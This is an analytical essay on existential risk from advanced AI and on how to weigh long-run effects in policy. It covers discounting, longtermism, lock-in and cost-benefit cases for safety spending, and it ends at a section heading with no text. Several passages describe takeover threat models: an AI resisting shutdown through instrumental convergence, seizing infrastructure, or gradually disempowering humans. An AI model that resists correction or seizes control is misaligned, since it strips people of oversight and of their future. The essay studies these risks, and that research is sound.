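# Judging decisions about advanced AI by their effects on the long-run future: existential risk, irreversibility, lock-in and long-lived institutions

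## What makes a risk from AI existential, and why governing it is a long-term problem

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is the risk that one occurs. Human extinction is the clearest case. An unrecoverable collapse of civilisation would also qualify, as would a bad state of the world that humanity survives but can never escape. Philosophers developed the idea in the early 2000s with nuclear war, engineered viruses and machine intelligence in mind. Much of the debate now concerns advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds expert humans across most intellectual work, including research to improve AI.

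Governments and companies already decide how quickly to build advanced AI systems, what to let them run, and who may have them. Some of these decisions may be impossible to undo, and their effects could continue long after the institutions that made them are gone. Judging such decisions takes some philosophy (how much do people who do not exist yet count?), some economics, and a good deal of political science.

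### What counts as existential

Most later writers start from the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Existential Risks* (2002). An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable. A worldwide recession is global and endurable. On this scheme, so is a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from it, however appalling it was. Only a risk that is both global and terminal is existential.

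A decade later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) put more weight on futures in which humanity survives but stagnates permanently, or reaches the height of its technology with dismal results. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord reduced the classes to three, based on which outcome becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world with an intact but terrible civilisation.

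Bostrom's 2002 example of extinction is a superintelligent machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. Ord described the other two outcomes in an interview with Andy Fitch. In one, a catastrophe damages the environment so badly that people can never rebuild, and they live as foragers from then on. In the other, which Ord calls a world in chains, a totalitarian regime gains power over the whole world and nobody can ever escape it.

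By contrast, a nuclear war that killed 99% of today's population would leave some 80 million survivors. Bostrom takes the case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that going from 99% killed to 100% is much worse than going from peace to 99%, because the survivors could carry on a history that might last another billion years. Whether Parfit is right depends on how one counts people not yet born. The war would be the worst event in human history, but it would probably fall short of an existential catastrophe, because one would expect the survivors' descendants to rebuild. Researchers use the broader term global catastrophic risk for dangers of this size, and as *Extinction of the human species* notes, only some of them would end in extinction.

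In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves asks whether the definition should depend on lost potential or on lost expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a world dictatorship had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever falling. Good futures would still be possible, so strictly speaking the potential would survive, but nearly all the expected value would be lost. Expected value is the more usable test for decision-makers, because nobody will ever be able to establish with certainty that good futures have become impossible.

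Irreversibility, path dependence and lock-in are related but distinct. A decision is irreversible if undoing it later would be impossible or prohibitively difficult. Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone another way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Petr Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of the Gauge Act of 1846, which settled the width of Britain's railway tracks. Lock-in is a sharp and lasting fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out, leaving few outcomes likely. It can be harmless, as with railway gauges.

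### A sudden loss of control, or a slow one

Most early writing on AI risk pictured a single decisive event. Ord told Fitch that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because of their minds, not their muscles, and that an AI system that outdid people at almost every task might take over that position. A system's capability doesn't determine its goals, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis). Whatever the goal, the system will usually get further if it keeps running and gathers resources, which gives it a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off (instrumental convergence). Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), calls this view of the risk the decisive hypothesis. In this scenario, the system can reach every important piece of infrastructure, each success gives it more means for the next, and human checks fail faster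 than anyone can restore them. Ord made suddenness part of the concept of existential catastrophe, writing in a passage Kasirzadeh quotes that a true one must be "the decisive moment of human history".

Kasirzadeh also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms from AI build up over years and weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks, until one shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In an illustration set in 2035, fake footage that looks real sways elections, and criminals get into homes through connected fridges and mirrors. Governments of every kind adopt mass surveillance, citizens begin to censor themselves, and people lose trust in the press and public institutions. Trading algorithms and opaque financial products unsettle economies that were already weak. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, causing a collapse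 that a healthier society might have avoided.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over society gradually, without a single decisive event. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to work, buy, vote, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over labour and thinking, that need shrinks. Votes and consumer choices then count for less, and people lose the leverage that came from being needed. Losses in one domain lead to losses in others, since whoever gains economic power can use it to shape politics and culture. All this could happen without anyone planning it or any machine rebelling. People end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes the paper. Kulveit and colleagues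 call the loss effectively irreversible, presumably because people would no longer have the influence they needed to reverse it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also describes three possibilities distinguished by the philosopher Adam Bales. AI systems might exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key part in determining humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Most people imagine domination when they hear "loss of control", but disenfranchisement could happen even while everyone is fed, housed and fairly content.

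### Whether people could recover

Bostrom remarked in 2012 that a plausible story of permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would not occur. Many AI scenarios still don't explain this, which is the central complaint of Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Evidence that AI could wreck institutions does not show that the survivors could never rebuild them, nor does evidence that people hand decisions to machines show that they could never take the decisions back, since people often delegate while keeping the right to change the arrangement. Even a failure to recover by a given date shows only that recovery is slow.

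Their bookkeeping makes the point exact. Let C be an AI catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let Q be the chance that humanity, once C has happened, still avoids every permanent bad ending. Then:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential catastrophe without C)

The last term covers slow disempowerment, which may involve no catastrophe of the ordinary kind. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose two advisers agree that C has a 20% chance of happening this century and that slow disempowerment adds 3%. One thinks recovery very likely and sets Q at 0.95, which gives 1% for the catastrophe branch and 4% in total. The other sets Q at 0.5 and gets 10% and 13%. Their estimates for the catastrophe branch differ tenfold only because they disagree about the chance of recovery. A lower Q does not necessarily mean a higher total risk,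 however. A safeguard that prevents the milder catastrophes will lower Q, because the ones that remain are worse, even while it lowers the total risk.

By this standard, the accumulative hypothesis is incomplete. Kasirzadeh gives good reasons why a weakened society would suffer more from a shock, but weakness alone does not explain why it would never recover. A collapse that took two centuries to repair would be endurable in Bostrom's sense. Gradual disempowerment meets the standard better because it includes a mechanism for permanence.

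Jedlička disputes that mechanism. He argues that both gradual accounts contain only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers, whereas people interpret what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters won attention for rules on AI through their strike in 2023. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI so differently that he thinks the whole world is unlikely to slide uniformly into powerlessness. He expects conflict, reversals and change at several speeds at once.

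This is a fair objection to how smoothly the story unfolds, but a weaker one to how it ends. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had a mostly short-lived effect, and the looms stayed. Strikes and revolts work when employers need workers and rulers need soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need, and they assume that AI-assisted security forces would contain an uprising. People have resisted new machines before, but none of those machines could also replace the police. The dispute is therefore about whether people would resist early enough, while employers and rulers still needed their labour and military service.

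### How likely it is, and on what evidence

By late 2026, frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, works largely through agents that carry out long tasks with little help. These agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. They also do part of the work of improving AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, a leading developer, estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

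Informed people disagree widely about the danger. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving does not claim that this figure is precise, and thinks the next two to ten years will decide the matter. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports Ord's "very rough" estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next hundred years. Bostrom described 10 to 20% for the century as fairly typical among people who had examined the question, but added that such estimates depend heavily on subjective judgement. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a number.

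Sceptics tend to dispute the timetable. *Are AI existential risks real*, a Brookings commentary from July 2025, granted that superintelligent AI could be extremely dangerous but called the prospect remote. It cited Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who expected general intelligence to take years and perhaps decades, and a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng that worrying about existential risk resembles worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Its best data came from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing methods would produce general intelligence. That question was about methods, so respondents could give either answer and hold any view about danger. The commentary also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI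 research at the level of an ordinary technician. This claim, its main reason for thinking there was plenty of time, is now out of date. Its other argument, that scarce money and attention should go first to harms already happening, depends less on the timetable.

None of these figures is a measurement, because there are no trials to base one on. Ord told Fitch that pinning down a 1% chance by experiment might take a thousand trials with at least ten bad outcomes among them. The figures also refer to different risks. Irving's concerns death from AI, while Ord's covers every cause and includes outcomes that people survive, so an average of the figures would mean very little.

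The reasons behind the numbers are more informative. *Why They Disagree* (2025) broke down speakers' arguments in the debate into chains of reasoning. Among the pessimists, the most common chain, which ten speakers used, was that technology grows faster than human wisdom and oversight. The fear that self-improving AI will escape control was nearly as common, followed by the fear that rapid progress will outrun safety work. All three are claims about relative speed. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether institutions can keep up, which policy can affect.

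Irving doubts that anyone will settle these disputes before it is too late to change course. If so, decision-makers have to act on a wide range of estimates, and Bostrom gives a reason to be wary of the very low ones. Suppose a careful analysis puts the risk of some disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is seriously flawed and the true risk is one in a hundred. That possibility alone contributes one in ten thousand to the overall risk, a hundred times the original estimate. The same doubt is no reason to raise an estimate like Irving's, which could just as easily be too high as too low.

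### Why ordinary government fits the problem badly

Ministers and legislators hold office for a few years at a time, and chief executives often serve no longer. But their decisions about AI may affect people living centuries or millennia from now. Ord told Fitch that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. Most of the people affected cannot vote, because they are children or, far more often, not yet born. A politician who slows a profitable technology for their sake loses votes at the next election and gets no thanks for it.

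Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that safety from extinction is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay for it, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to the others, and the world as a whole spends too little on it.

Societies have mostly become safer by learning from their mistakes. After an aircraft crashes, investigators study the wreckage and the next design is better. Mistakes also create political will, because voters can see the damage. An existential catastrophe leaves no chance to learn or respond afterwards, so Ord concludes that governments must act on foresight, with evidence that scientists find uncomfortably thin. He acknowledges that institutions that believe they may never fail even once could overreach and so lose some of humanity's potential. Didier Sornette, Sandro Lera and Ke Wu, in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026), add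 that inconsistent rules used to survive because events moved slowly enough to leave a margin for error, which AI at or above human level would remove.

The point about learning applies fully to a sudden loss of control, but less well to a gradual one, where harms appear along the way and a government can respond to them. However, each harm looks tolerable when it occurs, and the government can't tell from any of them whether the loss of control is still reversible.

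### The questions in order

A cabinet might have to decide whether AI systems may run the country's tax collection and welfare offices, with the human staff gone within five years. The proposal would save money and does not look like a catastrophe. To judge its long-run effects, the cabinet must first ask how much is at stake, which depends on how it counts people not yet born and whether it gives less weight to harms because they come later. Next it must ask whether the effect will last, since even a large effect is ordinary politics if later governments would override it in ten years. If the effect would last, the cabinet must ask whether anyone could undo it, which depends on practical things such as whether people who know the work will still exist and whether the law lets them take it back. The cabinet can simply try a change that a successor could easily reverse. If nobody could reverse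 it, the cabinet must decide how fast to go, with options ranging from a trial in a single office to agreements with other countries to slow frontier AI itself. It must also decide who will keep watch after all the current ministers have left office.

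## How to count effects on future generations

A cabinet considering whether to hand its tax and welfare offices to AI systems needs a way to weigh distant harms and people not yet born before it can say how much is at stake. Every reasonable method leads to the same answer for some decisions about AI, but in other cases the answer depends on the method chosen.

### Discounting for delay

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a benefit or harm counts for less because it comes later. At a rate r, an effect t years from now counts for 1/(1 + r)^t as much as the same effect today. At 3% a year, a $1 trillion loss 200 years from now counts for $2.7 billion, about 0.3% of its full value. At 1% it keeps 14% of its value, and at 0.1% it keeps 82%.

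Economists usually build the rate from a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the rate at which people's wellbeing counts for less merely because it lies in the future. Many economists add to it the chance that nobody will be around to receive the benefit. The term g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money does less good as people get richer. If η is 1, a pound does half as much good for someone with twice the income, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. So ηg lowers the value of future money because future people will probably be richer than we are.

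In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern, reporting to the UK government on climate change, set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus used 1.5%, 2 and roughly 2%, which gives 5.5%. A harm 200 years away counts for nearly 2,800 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. Largely for this reason, Stern called for deep cuts in emissions at once and Nordhaus for a gradual start. Nordhaus wanted the rate to match the returns people demand on their savings, because otherwise a government might pass over investments that would leave later generations richer. Stern thought people should not count for less because they are born later, and most philosophers agree. Economists reply that a δ near zero and a low η imply that the present generation ought to save an implausibly large share of its income for people who will be richer anyway.

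The formula needs care when applied to advanced AI because it takes growth as given. If AI made everyone far richer, g would be large, and a pound lost by our descendants would hardly matter. If a catastrophe left them poorer than us, g would be negative and the rate could fall below zero. If the loss is the people themselves, as in extinction, the relevant term is δ, because ηg adjusts the value of money and not of lives.

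Nobody knows the right discount rate, and in 1998 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that this uncertainty is a reason to give the distant future more weight. Suppose the correct rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The right method is to average the discounted values rather than the rates, which average 3%. Over 200 years, a benefit keeps 13.7% of its value at 1% and about 0.006% at 5%. The average is 6.8%, equivalent to a single rate of about 1.35%. Over ten years, the equivalent rate is 2.8%. The effective rate therefore falls towards the lowest plausible rate as the time horizon lengthens, because the high-rate case soon contributes almost nothing to the average.

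The UK Treasury follows this reasoning. In the 2022 edition of its Green Book, the manual for appraising public spending, the discount rate starts at 3.5% and steps down after 30 years, reaching 1% for effects more than 300 years away. The initial 3.5% comes from the Ramsey formula, with η at 1, growth at 2%, half a percentage point for pure time preference and a full point for the risk of a catastrophe or upheaval that would wipe out the benefits. At these declining rates, a benefit 200 years away keeps about 0.6% of its value. US agencies used rates of 3% and 7% from 2003. The Biden administration replaced these with 2% in November 2023 and allowed lower rates for the distant future, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 rules. An effect 200 years away has about a seventh of the weight at 3% that it had at 2%, and practically none at 7%. The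 2003 rules let an agency try a lower rate as a check when a regulation affects later generations.

The percentage point for catastrophe in the Treasury's discount rate is hard to justify when the purpose of a policy is to prevent catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, distinguish the risk that one person dies from the risk that everyone does. People can hedge against their own deaths by having children, but not against extinction, so extinction risk belongs in the discount rate even if people care about their descendants. A greater threat of extinction therefore makes people more impatient, and so less willing to pay to remove it. This may help explain why societies neglect such risks. As a guide to policy it would be circular, because a planner who puts the danger into the rate as a fixed number takes as given the risk that the spending is meant to change.

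### Whose lives count

Even without discounting, the stakes depend on which people count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choice. On a person-affecting view, the loss from human extinction next year would consist almost entirely of the early deaths of about eight billion people. On an impersonal view, it would also include everyone who might have lived afterwards, which is why Parfit thought extinction would be so much worse than a war that 1% of people survived.

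Lock-in poses a problem for person-affecting views. A major policy on AI changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after several generations the population will be almost entirely different from what it would otherwise have been. If the policy leaves those people under a stable tyranny, none of them could say that another policy would have been better for them, because they would never have been born under it. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A strict person-affecting view implies that hardly anything is wrong with a tyranny that begins in 200 years, as long as its subjects still have lives worth living, and few people can accept that implication.

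Impersonal views also have problems. Adding up everyone's wellbeing ranks a vast population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one that flourishes, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Averaging wellbeing avoids this, and *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) argues that the number of future people can still matter on the average view. If the average covers every creature, it includes the trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects alive at any time. Against so large a background, each additional person changes the average by almost the same tiny amount, so a billion people whose lives go better than the background average raise it about a billion times as much as one such person would.

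### Strong longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defended a more demanding version in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They hold that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and does most of its good there.

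Their argument rests mainly on how many people may live in the future. It builds on work by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* quotes his first premise: "Humanity may survive for millions, billions, or trillions of years". If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives a century, about 10^14 people are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10^24, which allows for some chance of space settlement and digital minds. They suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe this century is only 0.1%, and that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending would remove a hundredth of that risk. This would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, or by one in a trillion for each $100. Each $100 would then save an expected 100 lives if 10^14 people are to come, and a trillion lives on the main estimate. The same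 $100 spent on malaria nets saves about a fortieth of a life.

To get from what is best to what people ought to do, some longtermists add the premise that when the stakes are this high, the ordinary permission to favour oneself or one's own projects no longer applies. Anyone who rejects that premise can accept the arithmetic and still deny a duty to do what is best. Others object to the calculation itself, because a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous number outweighs everything else. A person who always acted on such products would give up any certain good for a minute chance of a large enough one, which philosophers call fanaticism.

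Bostrom drew a simpler rule from the same premises: maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He defended it in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014) by arguing that humanity's present level of technology is unlikely to last. Over a long enough period, humanity will either go extinct, which is permanent, or reach technological maturity and spread into space, after which it would probably continue to survive. If these are the only two likely outcomes, the chance of reaching the good one matters far more than anything else about how humanity gets there.

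Bostrom compared such rules with the way a chess program counts pieces because it cannot calculate to the end of the game, and called this one "at best, a rule of thumb". It would favour a 91% chance of a mediocre future over a 90% chance of a superb one. It is also difficult to use when choosing an action. In the same talk, Bostrom worked through whether to fund nanotechnology. Its benefits are a reason to fund it, and the weapons it could produce are a reason not to. Irresponsible people may build it if responsible ones don't, which favours funding, but extra money would also shorten the time to prepare. The argument continues through six reversals, so the decision depends on where the reasoning stops.

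### If the risk is high, the future is short

*High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, contains a short proof that higher existential risk does not necessarily make reducing it more valuable, although people who think the risk is high usually believe it does. The proof's moral assumptions are expected value, impersonal counting and no pure time preference, which a longtermist cannot easily reject.

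Let every century be worth v, and let every century carry the same risk r that humanity ends in it. (From here on r is this risk and not a discount rate.) Humanity survives i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With r at 20%, the whole future is worth four centuries like the present one. With r at 0.1%, it is worth 999.

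Now suppose that a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival brings the value of this century, v, and of everything after it, v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The gain from the policy is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

This value does not depend on the level of risk. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because a greater risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future one saves. Since f cannot exceed 1, even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one additional century.

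More generous assumptions raise the figure, but mostly for optimists. If each century's value grows with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 present centuries when r is 0.2%, but only 4.5 when r is 20%. If every century has the same value, even a policy that cuts the risk by a tenth in every century for ever is worth only five-ninths of a century when r is 20%. The reason is close to the one Growiec and Prettner gave for impatience. A risk of 20% a century is a hazard rate (the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet) of about 0.22% a year. It works like a discount rate more than twice Stern's δ, even for a pessimist who refuses on principle to discount the future.

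The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, thought that technological civilisations pass through a dangerous period and either destroy themselves or learn to live safely. If that is right, getting through the next century or two secures a very long future. Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a low level for good. If S is the value of the safe future, the gain becomes

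fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × S

The first part cannot exceed v, so the case depends on the second part. The table gives the result, in units of one present century, for a policy that cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
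| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

So the reply works only if the danger ends soon and the risk then stays at least two hundred times lower than today's for thousands of centuries. Thorstad doubts the reasons people give for expecting this. Humanity may grow wiser, but writers who say so rarely explain how a few better habits would reduce risk so much. A single world government would have at most about twenty times as many people to protect as a large country has now. Settlements on other planets would protect against asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence could presumably reach them. Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at one in six, and the risk from all natural causes, including asteroids, at one in 10,000.

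A growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner offers better support. As people become rich, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so a well-run society moves workers and researchers into safety until the risk falls towards zero. But the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas pessimists fear new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could steer one towards it. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, which pessimists deny.

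Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most here, that advanced AI might itself end the danger, for instance by giving one well-intentioned authority the means to manage every other risk. This is perhaps the only existing proposal that would work fast enough. But a political order strong enough to keep the risk at 0.01% for a million years would also be strong enough to make its own faults permanent, and Ord's "world in chains" would be just as stable. Anyone who defends AI safety work this way is relying on AI to lock in something good, and needs to explain why the effect would last.

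In a later exchange with a reader, Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the dangerous-period story can restore astronomical value on many assumptions, but the version has to be very strong. With a two-century danger and the same policy, such a chance is worth as much as one present century only if the safe future is worth more than 60 million present centuries. That is over six billion years at today's value, longer than the Earth will remain habitable, so future centuries would have to be far better or more populous than ours, or people would have to live elsewhere. Thorstad's wider aim is to lower longtermist estimates of value by factors of ten, one consideration at a time. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) does this by correcting estimates that treat the risk over all of time as though one action could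 reduce it, that ignore the other dangers a rescued humanity would still face, or that assume the population will stay as large as the planet allows.

### The case without distant generations

A government can justify spending heavily on safety without settling any of this. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that agencies use for road barriers and drug approvals. US agencies value preventing one expected death at around $10 million. With about 330 million Americans, lowering the chance that everyone dies by a tenth of a percentage point prevents 330,000 expected deaths, which is worth about $3.3 trillion before discounting. Shulman and Thornley estimated that a package of measures with an effect of that size over a decade would cost less than $400 billion. The calculation leaves out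 foreigners and future generations. Its weakest part is the tenth of a percentage point, which they judged rather than measured, but the package would still pay for itself if it achieved an eighth of that reduction.

They also think longtermists should use this argument in politics. Strong longtermism would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for small reductions in risk, and voters would reasonably refuse. In their view, cost-benefit analysis would secure most of the same protection, because the cheapest measures provide most of it.

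Safety can also reduce economic growth, a trade-off that Stanford economist Charles Jones studied in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society must decide when to stop using it. Jones values a year of life today at about six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss worth 6%, so it makes sense to continue. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer. With η at 1, the gain and the expected loss are equal after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times its starting level and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. With η at 2, they are equal after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

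Most estimates of η for individuals lie above 1, which favours caution. But Jones found that if AI also cured diseases and doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, people would accept a one-off extinction risk of around a quarter even with a high η, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption. This result depends on whom one counts, since a longer life can compensate people alive now for some risk of dying early, but on an impersonal view it can hardly make up for losing every later generation.

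Jones then estimated how much spending would be justified in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP in lost activity to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. This is the most people should be willing to pay, but the right amount also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones varied the assumptions about effectiveness and found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in a wide range of cases, even with no weight on future generations.

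Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, look beyond people alive today by adding up an infinite, discounted future, but at their central discount rate of 3%, about 95% of the weight falls within the first hundred years. Their planner chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and a world in which AI takes over all production and decisions. The takeover either raises growth to 30% a year or kills everyone immediately. With η at 1.5, the planner accepts the takeover only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The limit is 45% with η at 1 and about one in 90,000 with η at 2.

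The range is so wide because wellbeing has an upper limit, however rich people become, only when η is above 1. The 0.28% means that ordinary growth already delivers 99.72% of what the AI boom would, so the planner has almost nothing to gain. When η is 1 or less, there is no limit, and very fast growth can be worth nearly any gamble. Growiec and Prettner caution that η comes from how individuals spread their spending over time and take risks with their own money, so it may be a poor guide to what risks humanity should take with its existence.

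Their tables also show that a lower discount rate can make a planner less cautious, contrary to common belief. With η at 1, a planner who lowers the rate from 3% to 0.2% accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 88% instead of 45%, because the survivors' future wealth counts for more. With η at 1.5, the same change lowers the limit from 0.28% to 0.08%. If extinction is certain but comes later, the planner with the lower rate is more cautious at both values of η. Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with η at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. The 87.5% figure shows how much there is to lose, but a finance ministry cannot use it to decide how much to spend, because Growiec and Prettner do not model what the money would achieve.

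### Critics of longtermism in AI policy

Some critics accept the arithmetic but dispute the size of the risk. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would help AI systems with many different goals, but argues that they would not necessarily seize it regardless of the harm. Money would help most people, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things as well. The argument for catastrophe requires systems that care so little about everything else that they would permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the best-known formal theorems show that AI systems would be like this. The objection identifies a real gap, but the evidence that language models have such scruples is weak. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether it would give everyone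 tumours to speed up a cancer cure, and it refused, but a system's answer about an imaginary case is a poor guide to what it does when it has a task and the means to carry it out.

Others fear what longtermists would do with power over AI. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, criticises total utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximise the sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings, and treats longtermism as its offshoot. If AI systems can feel, and can turn a watt of power into more pleasure than a human can, the theory favours giving them nearly everything. Shulman and Bostrom once discussed a compromise in which such beings receive 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. Hendrycks fears that some staff at AI companies, if forced to choose, would give up a guarantee of human survival for a chance of an immensely happy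 universe of machines, perhaps by releasing systems that voters had decided to restrain. He does not claim that they want humans to die out.

Part of this evidence is weak. Hendrycks lists marriages and a shared house among Anthropic's leaders, and relies on one researcher, Andrew Critch, for the estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally better. But the point about definitions is substantial. Bostrom defined existential risk by the loss of intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a galaxy full of contented machines with no humans left would not count as an existential catastrophe. If an existential catastrophe is instead the loss of humanity's potential, the same future is the worst possible outcome. A regulator who adopts the phrase "existential risk" without saying which definition is meant leaves open whether humans may be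 replaced.

Hendrycks proposes that people give more weight to the wellbeing of those they are more closely connected to. This keeps humans ahead of machines, but it would also discount distant generations steeply, since nobody has a close connection to people living in the year 3000. It could also excuse favouring one's own nation or sex. One can refuse to replace humanity without this weighting, by holding that nobody may sacrifice human survival for more wellbeing.

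Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, announced plans for an institute that would warn newly elected progressives in the US Congress against longtermism and related ideas, which in Torres's view drive the race to build a "Digital God". nescio13 (2026), in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*, opposes longtermism but not effective altruism, the movement MacAskill co-founded for doing the most good with one's money. nescio13 asks whether effective altruists share the blame for the danger itself, now that Anthropic's stock market launch is expected to bring them large donations. These complaints are about people and influence, so they could be justified even if every argument for longtermism were sound. They don't affect the cost-benefit case, which doesn't rely on longtermism.

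### One delay, counted five ways

Suppose a country of 60 million people could postpone handing its public services to a powerful AI system for a year while engineers test it. The delay would cost $30 billion. The government values preventing a death at $5 million, so the delay is worthwhile if it saves 6,000 lives on average. The smallest cut in extinction risk that would justify the delay is 6,000 divided by the number of people counted. The third row counts 13 billion births in each of five centuries, because survival is worth five centuries in Thorstad's model at 20% risk.

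| Who counts | How many | Smallest cut in risk that justifies the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens alive now | 60 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Everyone alive now | 8 billion | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Expected future people if risk stays at 20% a century | 65 billion | 1 in 11 million |
| Future people if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species | 10^14 | 1 in 17 billion |
| Future people on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 10^24 | 1 in 170 billion billion |

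If the testing would plausibly cut the risk by one in a thousand, the delay passes on every row, and the ministers don't need to settle the philosophical questions. If the cut is one in a million, they must decide whether foreigners count. The choice between ordinary concern for others and strong longtermism matters only when the cut is far smaller, and estimates at that scale are too unreliable to use. An adviser who claims that a year's delay lowers the risk by one in a billion would have to be sure that it does not raise the risk by more than that, for example by letting a less careful country get ahead. The adviser would also have to weigh the benefit against any lives that faster medical progress would have saved during the year, a loss that Bostrom discussed in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

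## How to tell whether an effect will last

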